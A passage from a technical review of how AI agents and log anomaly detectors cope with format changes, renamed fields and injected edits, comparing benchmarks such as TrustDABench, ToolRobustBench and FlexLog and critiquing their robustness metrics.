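after   {"status":"success","data":{"flightNumber":"HAL123","scheduledDepartureTimeEst":"2:00 PM","status":"CONFIRMED"}}
```

The new version has two fields called `status` with different meanings. It also drops the seconds, so the edit is reversible only if every flight departs on a whole minute. The tools' parameters (the inputs that the agent has to supply) also got new names. The test software converted these back before running a tool, so a correct call with the new names worked.

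The study's measure, environment robustness, is the share of its clean accuracy that an agent keeps, with a maximum of 1:

*R* = min(edited accuracy / clean accuracy, 1).

The models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku (both 2024) to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 (all 2026). Most scored close to 1 on τ-bench and high on GAIA, so the measure hardly distinguishes between models. Their scores differed much more when the researchers reworded the user's instructions.

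In this ratio, as in the performance drop, repairs can offset breaks. The upper limit also biases the score downwards. If an edit has no effect but the ratio varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average score will be 0.96. On GAIA, the edits changed the questions as well as the tool output, for example by removing capital letters and adding "please", so the result doesn't isolate the effect of changes in data.

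Rabanser and colleagues note that their edits don't cover restructured databases or new versions of a tool's interface. They also define a harsher set of edits, not included in the main results, that shortens `flight_number` to `flt_no` and replaces `basic_economy` with `Y`. Airlines normally use `Y` for full-fare economy, so a model without the list of codes could book the wrong fare.

### Equivalent versions of the same table

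In *TrustDABench*, models answer questions about spreadsheets and CSV files and can run Python code. Shi and colleagues edited the files in 12 ways that don't change the correct answer, and sorted the edits into four levels of difficulty.

| Level | Edits |
|---|---|
| L0 | Reorder rows; reorder columns; rename a header; add a column with a similar name but another meaning |
| L1 | Rewrite values, such as `0.25` as `25%`; convert units |
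| L2 | Turn columns into rows or the reverse; split a CSV file into linked tables; group Excel headers under shared headings; split or merge Excel sheets |
| L3 | Add related but irrelevant columns; add rows that aren't observations, such as totals |

A program compared each edited file with the original, and a language model then worked out the answer without knowing what had changed. Ten experts reviewed the remaining candidates and kept about 86% of them. The final benchmark has 1,135 such edited cases.

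The failure rate is the share of edited versions that a model got wrong, counting only questions it answered correctly before the edit. One of the two question sets uses mostly Excel files, and the other uses only CSV files. Most of the models are from 2026.

| Model | Mostly Excel | CSV | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11.8% | 6.4% | 9.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 11.3% | 9.9% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 15.8% | 7.6% | 11.7% |
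| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.9% | 7.2% | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 16.4% | 9.9% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.0% | 9.4% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 21.4% | 12.2% | 16.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 34.9% | 39.0% | 37.0% |

These rates count correct answers that became wrong but not wrong answers that became correct, so they include answers that would have changed if the model had been run again on the original file. For several types of edit, including renamed headers and rewritten values, the researchers also required a plausible misreading that leads to a different result. A vendor's update doesn't have to meet that requirement, so ordinary format changes may cause fewer errors.

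Reordering rows or columns and renaming headers caused relatively few failures, probably because the models' code selects columns by name and a model can read the new headers before it writes the code. Splitting or merging Excel sheets was the second most harmful edit for seven of the eight models, though its effect varied greatly between models.

Adding rows that aren't observations did the most damage to every model. For example, a sales table might list amounts of 40 and 60, and a new version of the export tool might add a row labelled "Total" with 100. A model that sums the whole column would then get 200 instead of 100. The label makes the edit reversible, but the model has to use it to exclude the row.

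L3 edits caused failures 2.8 times as often as L0 edits, but L2 edits caused slightly fewer failures than L1 edits. Only Qwen3.6 27B failed more often at each successive level. Both L3 edits add material to the table, so the higher rate at L3 is weak evidence about changes that only reformat it.

The benchmark also includes irreversible edits that make a question unanswerable, such as giving two columns the same header. The model should refuse to answer or ask which column the user means. A full refusal scores 1, and identifying the problem but answering anyway scores 0.5. No model averaged more than 2.2% on the shared headers. The average across all models was 16.5% when the edit removed necessary information, so the models flagged a missing field more often than an ambiguous one. If an update accidentally gives two fields the same name, a model could answer confidently from the wrong column.

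### Identifying columns by their contents

A program can avoid depending on field names by looking at the values instead. *Schema-Agnostic Process Trace Construction* (Lim, Tan and Lau, 2026) describes one that reconstructs the sequence of events in a business process from database tables, without a language model. It uses statistics to find columns that look like identifiers or timestamps, links tables whose values overlap, and sorts the events by time. A small neural network then learns which events usually follow which.

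One study renamed up to 30% of the columns in an artificial dataset and removed up to 15% of the timestamps. Its main score measures how many of the correct events the program recovers.

| Version | Clean score | Harshest edits | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full program | 0.82 | 0.68 | 83% |
| Fixed rules only | 0.70 | 0.34 | 49% |

Names and timestamps changed together, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of renaming. The reason for the difference is also unclear, because the score measures the reconstructed sequences, and Lim and colleagues state that the neural network doesn't alter them. The result supports using a column's contents as a clue to its meaning, but it isn't evidence about how language models handle new names.

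### Interface changes, runtime errors and misleading content

Other faults in a tool can look like a format change but require a different response from the agent.

| Fault | Example | Does the agent have the facts? | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface change | `reservation_id` becomes `reservationId` | Yes, in a new form | Use the new form |
| Runtime error | The tool doesn't reply in time | Not yet | Try again |
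| Missing content | The reply lacks the outcome | No | Look elsewhere or answer "can't tell" |
| Misleading content | A description wrongly says that a tool can't read a file type | Only if it checks | Compare with another source |

Trying again can solve a timeout, but a renamed field will have the same new name on the next attempt.

Two benchmarks measure these faults separately. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested seven models on requests that each needed a single tool call. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 199 such requests. Most of the 21 were open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The table shows the average drop in success, in percentage points.

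| Change | *ToolRobustBench* | *AgentRobustBench* |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and names | 6 | Under 5 |
| Runtime errors | 29 | About 30 |
| Missing, altered or misleading content | 52 | About 40 |

The rows are only roughly comparable across the two studies. The first row covers new tool names and vaguer descriptions in *ToolRobustBench*, but typos and faithful rewording in *AgentRobustBench*. In the last row, *ToolRobustBench* altered the data that a tool returned, while *AgentRobustBench* put misleading information in tool names and descriptions. Still, in both studies, changes in wording did far less harm than the other faults.

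In *ToolRobustBench*, success rates ranged from 85.6% for GPT-5.4 mini to 96.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the tool's interface changed, and from 31.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 56.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when its output changed. Some of the altered output no longer contained the answer. When the edit removed evidence, the success rate was only 14%, and a person who checked 60 of these cases could recover at least part of the answer in 41.

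The edits in *ToolRobustBench* that most resemble format drift in returned data are those that disturb its structure. The models succeeded on these 46% of the time, far below the scores that Rabanser and colleagues found for reformatted responses. Rabanser and colleagues' edits kept nearly all the values readable. *ToolRobustBench* checked whether answers were recoverable only for edits that removed evidence, so it is uncertain how many of the failures on disturbed structure were avoidable.

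One of the runtime errors in *AgentRobustBench* is a message that a parameter is no longer valid. In a real system, this would signal an interface change, but the benchmark treats it as temporary, so the right response is to repeat the correct call. A model that sensibly drops the parameter may therefore lose credit.

Rabanser and colleagues also tested runtime errors separately from format changes, and most models again scored near the maximum. The test selected 20% of tool calls for a fault, but the published code retries each selected call up to three times. Given the stated chances of recovery, only about 2% of all calls would return an error to the agent, so the high scores are weak evidence that agents handle errors well.

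### When the smallest edit does the most damage

*AgentPerturb*, which an earlier section mentioned for its surprising result about edit size, made 67 changes to the tools of Hunyuan-3-High (2026).

| Edit, from smallest to largest | Cases | Drop in success, in points | Equivalent net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a tool's description | 19 | 21.1 | 4 tasks |
| Change the permitted values of a parameter | 6 | 16.7 | 1 task |
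| Add a tool that doesn't exist | 23 | 4.3 | 1 task |
| Remove a tool | 19 | 5.3 | 1 task |

Replacing a description also increased the tokens used in successful runs by about 98,000 on average. The evidence for the exact order is weak because the groups are small and contain different tasks.

The new descriptions were also false. According to one, a tool for reading text files accepted only certain file types. The tool still worked, so no error message revealed the problem, whereas calling a nonexistent tool produces an error immediately. In *AgentRobustBench*, faithful rewording of descriptions had little effect. The *AgentPerturb* result is therefore evidence about misleading content, and it doesn't show that a vendor's harmless rewording would lower success by 21 points.

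### How one misread field affects later steps

Suppose a log tool writes 11 October 2003 as `10/11/2003` until an update puts the day first. An agent investigating the failed login receives `11/10/2003` and reads it as 10 November. It searches the firewall log for that day, finds no outside connection to `web01` and concludes that the attempt came from inside the company. It recommends locking an employee's account.

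Each later step is reasonable given the wrong date, and none produces an error message. The agent can avoid the mistake if the tool's documentation states the new order. If it doesn't, the date is ambiguous until a value such as `13/10/2003` appears.

Rerunning the task is unlikely to reveal the problem, because an agent that misreads the date once will probably misread it the same way again.

The last visible error can also point to the wrong cause. In *ToolRobustBench*, renaming a tool could lead a model to choose the wrong tool and then fill in the wrong arguments. Zheng, Wu and Chang traced each failure to the earliest faulty stage and found that in 35% of failures after interface changes, the last visible error differed from the first error.

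They checked this method by correcting the stage it identified as the cause. This fixed 23 of 28 failures in which a later error seemed to follow from an earlier one. In a separate test with changed interfaces, listing familiar names beside the new ones raised GPT-5.4 mini's success from 21 of 30 tasks to all 30, which supports the diagnosis that the new names had caused the errors. But each task involved only one tool call, so these results don't show how far an error spreads in a longer investigation.

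*AgentPerturb* includes longer tasks. It reviews all 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) failed after an edit but had succeeded without one. In 13 of them, the agent accepted a corrupted value and used it in later steps. In 27, it never mentioned that anything might be wrong, and in none of the 30 did it suggest that its input had changed. An engineer therefore can't rely on the agent to report a problem with its input. Many of the edits had removed or falsified information, so the runs don't show how often a harmless format change would cause the same chain of errors.

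## Log-analysis models under simulated and real software changes

Many log-analysis models output only a label or a number, so a format change shows up as extra alarms or missed faults. Two designs are common. A classifier learns from labelled examples to mark a sequence of log messages, such as all those from one job, as normal or anomalous. If an update rewords a message, the classifier may no longer connect it with those examples. A surprisal detector needs no examples of faults, because engineers train a language model on normal logs and use its prediction error on each new record as the anomaly score. Anything unfamiliar, including a new format, can raise this score.

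### How a harmless format causes false alarms

Let *x* be a record with tokens *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, and let *S* be the set of positions that count towards the score. The score is the mean surprisal

*s*(*x*) = −(1/|*S*|) Σ log *p*(*xₜ* | *x*₁, …, *xₜ*₋₁), summed over every *t* in *S*,

where |*S*| is the number of scored positions and *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A token with a probability of 50% adds 0.7 nats to the sum, and one with a probability of 1% adds 4.6.

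The formula does not account for whether a surprising token matters. Suppose a record has 15 header tokens with an average surprisal of 0.2 nats and 25 message tokens with an average of 1.0. The detector raises an alarm when the average for the whole record exceeds 1.0. The table shows this record and one in which a fault adds 15 nats to the message's total surprisal, each before and after a change in format.

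| Record | Calculation | Score | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, old format | (3 + 25) / 40 | 0.70 | No |
| Anomalous, old format | (3 + 25 + 15) / 40 | 1.08 | Yes |
| Normal, new timestamp style at 2 nats per header token | (30 + 25) / 40 | 1.38 | Yes |
| Anomalous, with 40 extra tokens at 0.05 nats each | (3 + 25 + 15 + 2) / 80 | 0.56 | No |

In this example, the new timestamp style raises a normal record's score above a real fault's, and it would do so for every record. In the last row, the detector misses the fault because the format repeats the same field names. This adds tokens that the model may soon learn to predict from earlier records in the same input, and these tokens lower the mean.

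AUROC, a common measure of such detectors, would not reflect the false alarms if the new format raised every score equally. It is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous record scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, with 0.5 expected from guessing, so adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged. A detector with a fixed alarm threshold would still flag nearly every record. If only some machines have received the update, AUROC also falls, because their normal records score higher than other machines' faults.

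### The choice of scored fields

In *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, Angdembay (2026) measured how much the choice of *S* matters, using simulated workplace logs in which some workers misuse their access. Angdembay wrote each worker's day as text and fine-tuned language models, mainly Qwen3-8B (2025), on the days of workers with no recorded misuse. The text included profile fields (such as the calendar, the worker's place in the organisation and simulated personality scores) and behaviour fields (such as sessions and activities).

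Angdembay scored the same predictions in three ways. The table gives the AUROC for comparing days across all workers and for comparing each insider's misuse days with that person's normal days.

| Scored fields | All workers | Within each insider |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.663 | 0.684 |
| Profile | 0.464 | 0.523 |
| Behaviour | 0.843 | 0.851 |

Dropping the profile fields from the score raised the within-insider figure by 0.167 (95% interval 0.123 to 0.214) and improved it for 58 of the 70 insiders. The profile fields contained almost no information about which days involved misuse but still contributed to the mean. In a system log, a timestamp or a program name could have the same effect. The result shows how much irrelevant fields can distort a ranking, but Angdembay didn't change the log format, so it doesn't measure how many false alarms a new format would cause.

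Fields left out of the score can still affect it. When Angdembay paired a day's behaviour with another worker's profile, the fine-tuned model predicted the unchanged behaviour fields less well. The model showed no such effect before fine-tuning. By analogy, if an engineer leaves the header out of *S* but keeps it in the input, a header change may still raise the message's surprisal.

### An early comparison of BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet

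A detector can apply the same principle to whole messages instead of tokens. In *Robust and Transferable Anomaly Detection in Log Data using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Ott, Bogatinovski and colleagues (2021) used BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet to turn log templates into vectors. They then trained a small recurrent network on logs from OpenStack, a cloud system, to predict each message from the preceding ones. One version predicted the next message's vector, and the other chose its template from a list. The detector raised an alarm when the prediction was poor.

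For this purpose, the vector for `VM Create finished` should be close to the one for `VM Create completed` and far from the one for `VM Fatal error`. Ott and colleagues tested this by deleting, replacing or inserting words in normal messages, with a setting for how many words to change. They also deleted, moved or repeated whole messages. They counted any alarm on an altered message as false because the original messages were normal. The table gives the F1 scores.

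| Network predicts | Altered | BERT | GPT-2 | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next vector | Words | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| Next vector | Message sequence | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| Next template | Words | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Next template | Message sequence | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.53 |

GPT-2 had both the highest score and one of the lowest, depending on what the network predicted. BERT's scores were more consistent. In a second test, the researchers altered 15% of the messages and let the network train briefly on the altered logs. When the network used GPT-2 and predicted vectors, F1 was 0.08 after mild alterations and 0.97 after severe ones. A detector that tolerates rewording should not score far higher when the rewording is heavier, so these results are too erratic to rank the three models.

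The tables also don't include scores at each level of alteration or scores for the unaltered logs, so a reader can't calculate how much performance dropped. Replacing words at random can change a message's meaning. Ott and colleagues expected heavily altered messages to look more anomalous, which conflicts with counting every alarm on those messages as false.

### FlexLog

*LLM meets ML* (2025) tests a classifier called FlexLog on real and injected changes. FlexLog combines Mistral Small, a 22-billion-parameter language model from 2024, with three much simpler models: a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a small neural network. The simpler models use the number of times each template occurs in a sequence. Mistral Small is fine-tuned on labelled sequences and uses the wording of the templates. FlexLog averages the four models' votes and reports an anomaly if the average is above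 one half.

A parser first removes headers and replaces values with placeholders, so the study tests only changes in message wording and in the order or presence of messages. If Mistral returns no valid label after repeated attempts, the program counts its vote as "normal", so an output failure can look like a missed fault.

The real changes come from LOGEVOL, a dataset that Huo and colleagues built by running the same workloads on two versions of Hadoop and two of Spark. They also injected 18 types of fault, such as network failures and killed processes. They trained each detector on the older version and tested it on the newer one. To prevent a detector from scoring well by recognising sequences it had already seen, they removed test sequences that also occurred in the training data, which were 84% of the Hadoop sequences and 50% of the Spark ones.

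On Hadoop, the upgrade lowered F1 scores only slightly, even though a third of the new version's templates were absent from the old one. FlexLog's score fell from 0.993 on the old version to 0.982 on the new one. The score of LightAD, which picks the best of three simple models, fell from 0.997 to 0.980. On Spark, FlexLog's score fell from 0.984 to 0.892, a larger drop than it had under any injected change.

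SYNEVOL injects changes into the Spark 2 logs at rates from 5% to 30%. Template edits add, remove or replace a word. Sequence edits remove or repeat a message or shuffle a few neighbouring ones, and are meant to keep the label the same. FlexLog scored between 0.948 and 0.987 across all rates, with its lowest score when 30% of templates were edited.

Many of these edits were small compared with the input. One edit inserted the word "so" into a long message about access permissions. At the 30% rate, 55% of the sequence edits involved a single message, though some sequences had around a thousand messages.

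The test records also changed with the rate. At 5%, removing duplicates excluded 54% of the sequences with template edits, but at 30% it excluded only 18%, because fewer of the edited sequences still matched the training data. The harsher tests therefore included many near-copies of training sequences that the milder tests left out. This may have made the harsher tests easier, so the nearly flat scores are weak evidence that severity doesn't matter.

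The test sets also contained few anomalies. The study's error analysis implies an average of about 38 per set, so each one that FlexLog missed lowered recall, the share of anomalies found, by about 2.6 percentage points. The researchers repeated each experiment five times, which measures variation in training and output but doesn't add anomalies. Their significance test also doesn't pair answers to the same records.

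The first four rows of the next table compare FlexLog with reduced versions of itself. The injected columns show averages over all rates. The last column comes from a test on attack types missing from the training data, which is a change in events, not format.

| Version | Hadoop 3 | Spark 3 | Injected, Spark | Injected, Hadoop file system | New attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full FlexLog | 0.982 | 0.892 | 0.971 | 0.972 | 0.704 |
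| Without Mistral | 0.975 | 0.841 | 0.936 | 0.939 | 0.664 |
| Without the decision tree | 0.973 | 0.875 | 0.959 | 0.948 | 0.670 |
| Mistral alone | 0.998 | 0.962 | 0.979 | 0.928 | 0.612 |
| Llama 3.1 8B in place of Mistral | 0.941 | 0.850 | 0.970 | 0.949 | 0.664 |

On both real upgrades, Mistral alone did better than the full system. The researchers attribute the Spark result to the training data, in which only 16% of sequences were anomalous, too few for the simple models. The voting rule probably contributed, because the researchers left out the nearest-neighbour model on Spark for performing poorly, and Mistral could then report an anomaly only if at least one of the two remaining models agreed. Both rely on template counts, which rewording disrupts. The full system did clearly better on new attacks and on the Hadoop file system logs, where the injected edits changed only the sequence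 of messages.

The study also concludes that Mistral is especially useful for unseen templates, but its error analysis gives little support for this. On Spark 3, adding Mistral corrected the system's result for only six sequences, two of which (33%) contained an unseen template. In the whole test set, the share of sequences with an unseen template was slightly higher, at 38%.

Two further components matter less for format changes. Adding descriptions of unfamiliar system calls to the prompt raised the average score on new attacks from 0.660 to 0.704. Storing earlier answers cut the time per Spark sequence from 1.09 to 0.84 seconds, but a stored answer can be reused only when an identical sequence recurs. After an update rewords a common message, the stored answers for sequences containing it can no longer be used.

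### Fine-tuned GPT-3 and prompted GPT-4

*Anomaly Detection on Unstable Logs with GPT Models* (Hadadi, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the first version of this study, compared two ways of using a language model as a classifier: fine-tuning a small GPT-3 model on labelled sequences, and giving GPT-4 Turbo (2023) instructions with either ten labelled examples or none.

On the Hadoop upgrade, fine-tuned GPT-3's F1 score fell from 0.998 to 0.989, and GPT-4's score with ten examples fell from 0.936 to 0.905. Hadadi and colleagues do not mention removing test sequences that also appeared in training, so GPT-3's score may partly reflect such overlap.

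The difference was much larger on logs from the Hadoop file system. With 30% of sequences edited, GPT-3 scored 0.938 and GPT-4 scored 0.514. But GPT-4 had scored only 0.666 before any edit, so most of the gap came from the task rather than the edits. GPT-3 still found 98.5% of the anomalies at the 30% edit rate, but the share of its alarms that were false rose from about 0.6% to 10.4%.

GPT-3's score also varied with the type of edit. It was 0.991 when the edits removed messages, 0.979 when they repeated messages and 0.953 when they shuffled them. LogRobust, the older detector, scored 0.990 on shuffled sequences. Hadadi and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 is less sensitive to order, but they didn't test this explanation.

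Without examples, GPT-4 labelled most normal sequences in the file system logs as anomalous. Its F1 score fell by only 2.8 points, from 0.078 to 0.050, because it was already close to zero. Both models are old, so the comparison is weak evidence of what current models can do with instructions alone.

### A robustness score that rewards a poor detector

In *Towards Understanding LLM-Based Log Anomaly Detection* (September 2026), Li, Wang and Lu published a broader comparison. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B (2023) on the HDFS, BGL and Thunderbird logs, the last two from supercomputers, then added structural, semantic and label noise at rates of 5%, 15% and 25%. F1 stayed high throughout, and structural noise lowered it less than the other two kinds, especially at the higher rates.

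Li and colleagues don't define the individual structural and semantic edits. Some of the semantic edits may have changed whether a sequence was anomalous, in which case a lower score would partly reflect correct predictions.

Label noise changes the answer stored with a record, for example by marking a failed disk as normal. The record itself stays the same, so label noise is not input drift. A model trained on such labels learns some wrong answers, and a model tested against them has some correct answers scored as wrong. Neither result shows how the model handles a new format.

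To compare methods, the study converts each change in F1 to a relative score and averages the results:

*E* = 100 × (1 − |F1 clean − F1 noisy| / F1 clean).

The score ignores how good the detector was to begin with:

| Method | Clean F1 | Noise robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned | 98.89 | 99.92 |
| BART, an older and smaller model | 97.78 | 91.01 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 60.93 | 100.00 |

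Chain-of-thought prompting, which here means asking a model to reason step by step without further training, has a perfect robustness score (last column) but is the worst of the three detectors. BART would still have an F1 of about 89 after losing 9% of its clean score, so the robustness score alone is a poor basis for choosing a detector.

Another problem is that the formula takes an absolute value, so a rise in F1 from 60 to 66 gives the same score, 90, as a fall from 60 to 54. The study also leaves out any answer from a prompted model that isn't a valid label, so noise that made more answers invalid might not lower the score.

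A perfect score of 100 is worth checking, because it means that F1 stayed the same, to within rounding, under every kind and level of noise. That is expected for noisy training labels, since the prompted model doesn't train on them, but it would be unusual for edited log text. One possible reason is that the edits never reached the model.

### Noise that changes the right answer

The same doubt about meaning affects CyberTeam, a benchmark of 30 tasks that security analysts perform when investigating a threat. In *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting*, Meng, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4 (all 2025) on threat reports with two kinds of noise. They randomly inserted or replaced small pieces of text, or used a paraphrasing model to reword the reports.

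When surface errors affected 10% of the input, performance fell by less than 5% across tasks. Paraphrasing caused a much larger fall. Meng and colleagues conclude that models handle surface errors fairly well but struggle with shifts in meaning.

However, they describe the paraphrases as introducing "misleading or shifted context", so some probably changed the correct answer. One of the benchmark's tasks is to decide whether an attack needs the victim to do something. Suppose the original report says that an attachment contacted the attacker's server after an employee opened it, and the paraphrase omits the employee's action. The correct answer changes from "yes" to "can't tell", but the label is still "yes", so a model that answers correctly from the new text is marked wrong.

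Human reviewers could identify such cases by answering from the edited text alone, as in the earlier procedure for checking edits. Even without those cases, the result would apply mainly to prose, where typos are easier to repair than in addresses and other identifiers.

### How well injected changes predict a real upgrade

*LLM meets ML* allows a more direct comparison of simulated and real changes than most studies, because the detectors tested on SYNEVOL and on the real Spark upgrade had the same Spark 2 training data. The table gives F1 scores for the five detectors trained on labelled anomalies, followed by three trained without them. NeuralLog uses BERT to represent messages, and CNN is a small convolutional network. LogCluster groups similar sequences, and DeepLog and LogAnomaly predict the next message.

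| Detector | Spark 2, unedited | 30% of sequences edited | 30% of templates edited | Spark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexLog | 0.984 | 0.974 | 0.948 | 0.892 |
| LightAD | 0.968 | 0.961 | 0.923 | 0.829 |
| LogRobust | 0.952 | 0.935 | 0.938 | 0.757 |
| CNN | 0.935 | 0.921 | 0.900 | 0.840 |
| NeuralLog | 0.777 | 0.750 | 0.760 | 0.834 |
| LogCluster | 0.794 | 0.712 | 0.556 | 0.485 |
| DeepLog | 0.475 | 0.193 | 0.160 | 0.122 |
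| LogAnomaly | 0.441 | 0.242 | 0.250 | 0.216 |

Tests with injected edits greatly underestimated the harm the real upgrade did to the first four detectors. The upgrade lowered their scores by 9 to 20 points, compared with 1 to 5 points for the template edits. The tests also did not predict the detectors' ranking. LogRobust came second of the five with edited templates but last on Spark 3, where its precision, the share of alarms that were correct, fell from 94% to 70%. NeuralLog did better after the upgrade than before it.

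For the last three, the results with edited templates were within 0.07 of the real result. DeepLog raises an alarm when the next message isn't among those it predicted, so almost any new template can trigger one, whether a developer or a test program created it. On Spark 3, only 8% of its alarms were correct, close to the 10% with edited templates. A surprisal detector works on the same principle, so injected changes may also predict its false alarms reasonably well, but none of these studies tested that.

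The size of the change doesn't explain the poor forecasts. About 91% of the sequences in the SYNEVOL tests contained a template absent from the training data, compared with 38% of those from Spark 3, yet the real upgrade did more harm to most of the detectors trained on labelled anomalies.

A likelier reason is that the upgrade changed more than the wording of log messages. FlexLog raised almost no false alarms on Spark 3, but it missed about 14 of 72 anomalies, compared with one of 33 on the unedited Spark 2 logs. The same faults may have left different traces in the new version, which adding or removing a word in the old logs can't reproduce. Part of FlexLog's drop may therefore reflect a change in events rather than in input format. A tester could separate the two effects by rewriting the Spark 2 messages in their Spark 3 wording, keeping the events the same, and comparing the result with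 the score on the real Spark 3 logs.

The comparison covers one upgrade of one program, and the Hadoop upgrade hardly affected FlexLog. In the study of Service X, LogRobust also scored lower on real changes than on injected ones, though the two tests used different systems. An engineer with only one version of the software can still use injected edits to find detectors that fail easily, but a high score on such edits is much weaker evidence that a detector will keep working after the next release.

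## Whether models follow content or surface form

If a detector's score stays the same after a template edit, the detector may have recognised the event behind the message, or the edited words may have had little influence on its output. These explanations differ in whether the model follows content (the facts a record reports) or surface form (how the record is written).

### What a changed answer shows

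The argument from a changed answer to reliance on surface form has four premises:

1. The edit keeps the facts in the record, so the right answer stays the same.
2. The prompt, the model version and the scoring stay the same.
3. The answer changes more often than it does in repeated runs on the unedited record.
4. A model whose answer depended only on the facts would answer both versions alike.

It follows that the form of the record affected the answer. In symbols, let *c*(*x*) be the facts in record *x*. If the output depended on the facts alone, it would be some function *g* of them:

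*f*(*x*) = *g*(*c*(*x*)).

If a model's output depended only on the facts *c*(*x*) in its input *x*, any edit *t* with *c*(*t*(*x*)) = *c*(*x*) would leave the output unchanged. A changed output therefore rules out dependence on the facts alone, but it doesn't show that the facts had no effect. A model could interpret `Failed` correctly in 95 out of 100 layouts and incorrectly in the other five.

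The first premise is the easiest to get wrong, because people and programs both misjudge what an edit does. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) examines 529 edits in which crowd workers tried to change the opinion about food or service in a review. The sample deliberately included many failures, and in 89 cases most labellers saw no such change. Two language models used as judges rejected 84% of these failures, but also half of the edits that the labellers had judged correct.

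An edit can also keep the right answer while changing the facts. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026) edited logic problems by changing, for example, "the blue book is to the right of the yellow book" to "left", and used a solver program to confirm that the answer stayed the same. Gemma 3 27B, a 2025 model, changed between right and wrong on 16% of the edited problems from the FOLIO dataset after one edit, and on 27% after two. Its accuracy stayed at 81% to 82%. Some of these changes may be random. The rest show that the model didn't follow the logic reliably, but they aren't evidence that wording misled it, because the premises had changed.

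### Why a stable answer shows less

A stable answer does not show that a model followed the content. The model from the first section that answers "no" to everything is also stable, as is a model that saw a test question in training and recalls its answer. A model may also rely on a surface feature that the edit left unchanged, such as the program name `sshd`.

Even a model that does read the record can make the same mistake in both versions. If it reports every time an hour late, it will do so before and after a change of date style, and the two answers will agree. *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* (2026) analyzes this problem for models that read values from charts. If a model reads every value 10% too high, doubling all the values won't reveal the error, because the answers double as they should. Adding a constant to every value would reveal that error, but not the error of a model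 that reads every value five units too high.

### Pairs of edits

The remedy is the control described earlier, a label-changing edit of similar size for each label-preserving one. In the failed OpenSSH login, changing `Failed` to `FAILED` keeps the outcome and is about as large an edit as the change to `Accepted`, which reverses it. For a model that correctly answers "no" to "Did the login succeed?" on the original record, there are four possible patterns:

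| | Answers "no" for `FAILED` | Answers "yes" for `FAILED` |
|---|---|---|
| Answers "yes" for `Accepted` | Content-tracking | Overreacting |
| Answers "no" for `Accepted` | Unresponsive | Misdirected |

An overreacting model treats any departure from the usual word as a different outcome. An unresponsive model misses the outcome that matters, but would appear robust in a test with only the `FAILED` edit. In the misdirected pattern, the model changes its answer in response to capitals but not to a different outcome. This pattern may be due to chance if it appears on only a few records.

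A tester needs to count these patterns record by record. If a model is right on 80% of the `FAILED` versions and 80% of the `Accepted` versions, the share of records with the content-tracking pattern could be anywhere from 60% to 80%, depending on how many errors fall on the same records.

The content-tracking pattern is also compatible with a simple rule, such as answering "yes" whenever the word "accepted" appears. A further edit can test for this by renaming the account:

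```
Failed password for accepted from 192.0.2.7 port 50122 ssh2
```

The right answer is still "no", but a model that only looks for the word would say "yes".

For models that output a score instead of an answer, *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) defines two separate measures. The models it tests score how well a caption matches an image. With *s* as the score of the original caption, *s*′ that of a paraphrase and *s*† that of a caption with a wrong object, colour or number, the measures are

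invariance error = mean of |*s* − *s*′|

positive rate = share of pairs with *s* > *s*†.

A model that gave every caption nearly the same score would have a very low invariance error, but its positive rate could be close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The two edits in a pair should also have the same form. *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (2026) describes networks trained to give the same answer when a harmless piece is attached to a graph. Such a network can meet the training objective by responding less to anything attached. One model became less sensitive to attachments that changed the answer, but not to answer-changing edits of the original graph. The two tests differed in other ways, so the cause of this discrepancy is uncertain. For logs, the safe course is to match the form of the edits. If the harmless edits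 add a field such as `version=9.8`, some of the label-changing edits should add one too, such as `simulated=true` when the question is whether the attempt was real.

### Familiar problems and recalled answers

Thatikonda and colleagues also compared single edits that changed the right answer with single edits that kept it. The table shows the change in accuracy on FOLIO, in percentage points, for four of their seven models (2024 and 2025). The last column is the share of answer-changing edits after which the model still gave the original answer.

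| Model | Right answer kept | Right answer changed | Gave the original answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | +3.6 | −23.3 | 27.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | +5.3 | −21.3 | 42.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.1 | −22.7 | 15.9% |
| Phi-4-mini | −0.5 | −4.7 | 23.2% |

All four models would have looked stable in a test with only label-preserving edits. Thatikonda and colleagues interpret the drops as a possible sign of remembered answers, and they count a model as retaining answers if it gives the original one more than 10% of the time. But FOLIO questions have three possible answers, so a model that guessed would give the original one about a third of the time. Only Llama 3 8B gave it clearly more often than that. The drops may instead have occurred because the changed problems were harder, which is how the researchers explain Qwen3 4B's result. On a second set of puzzles, about the order of objects, the drops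 were smaller, and the larger Gemma models gave the original answer less often than the smallest one.

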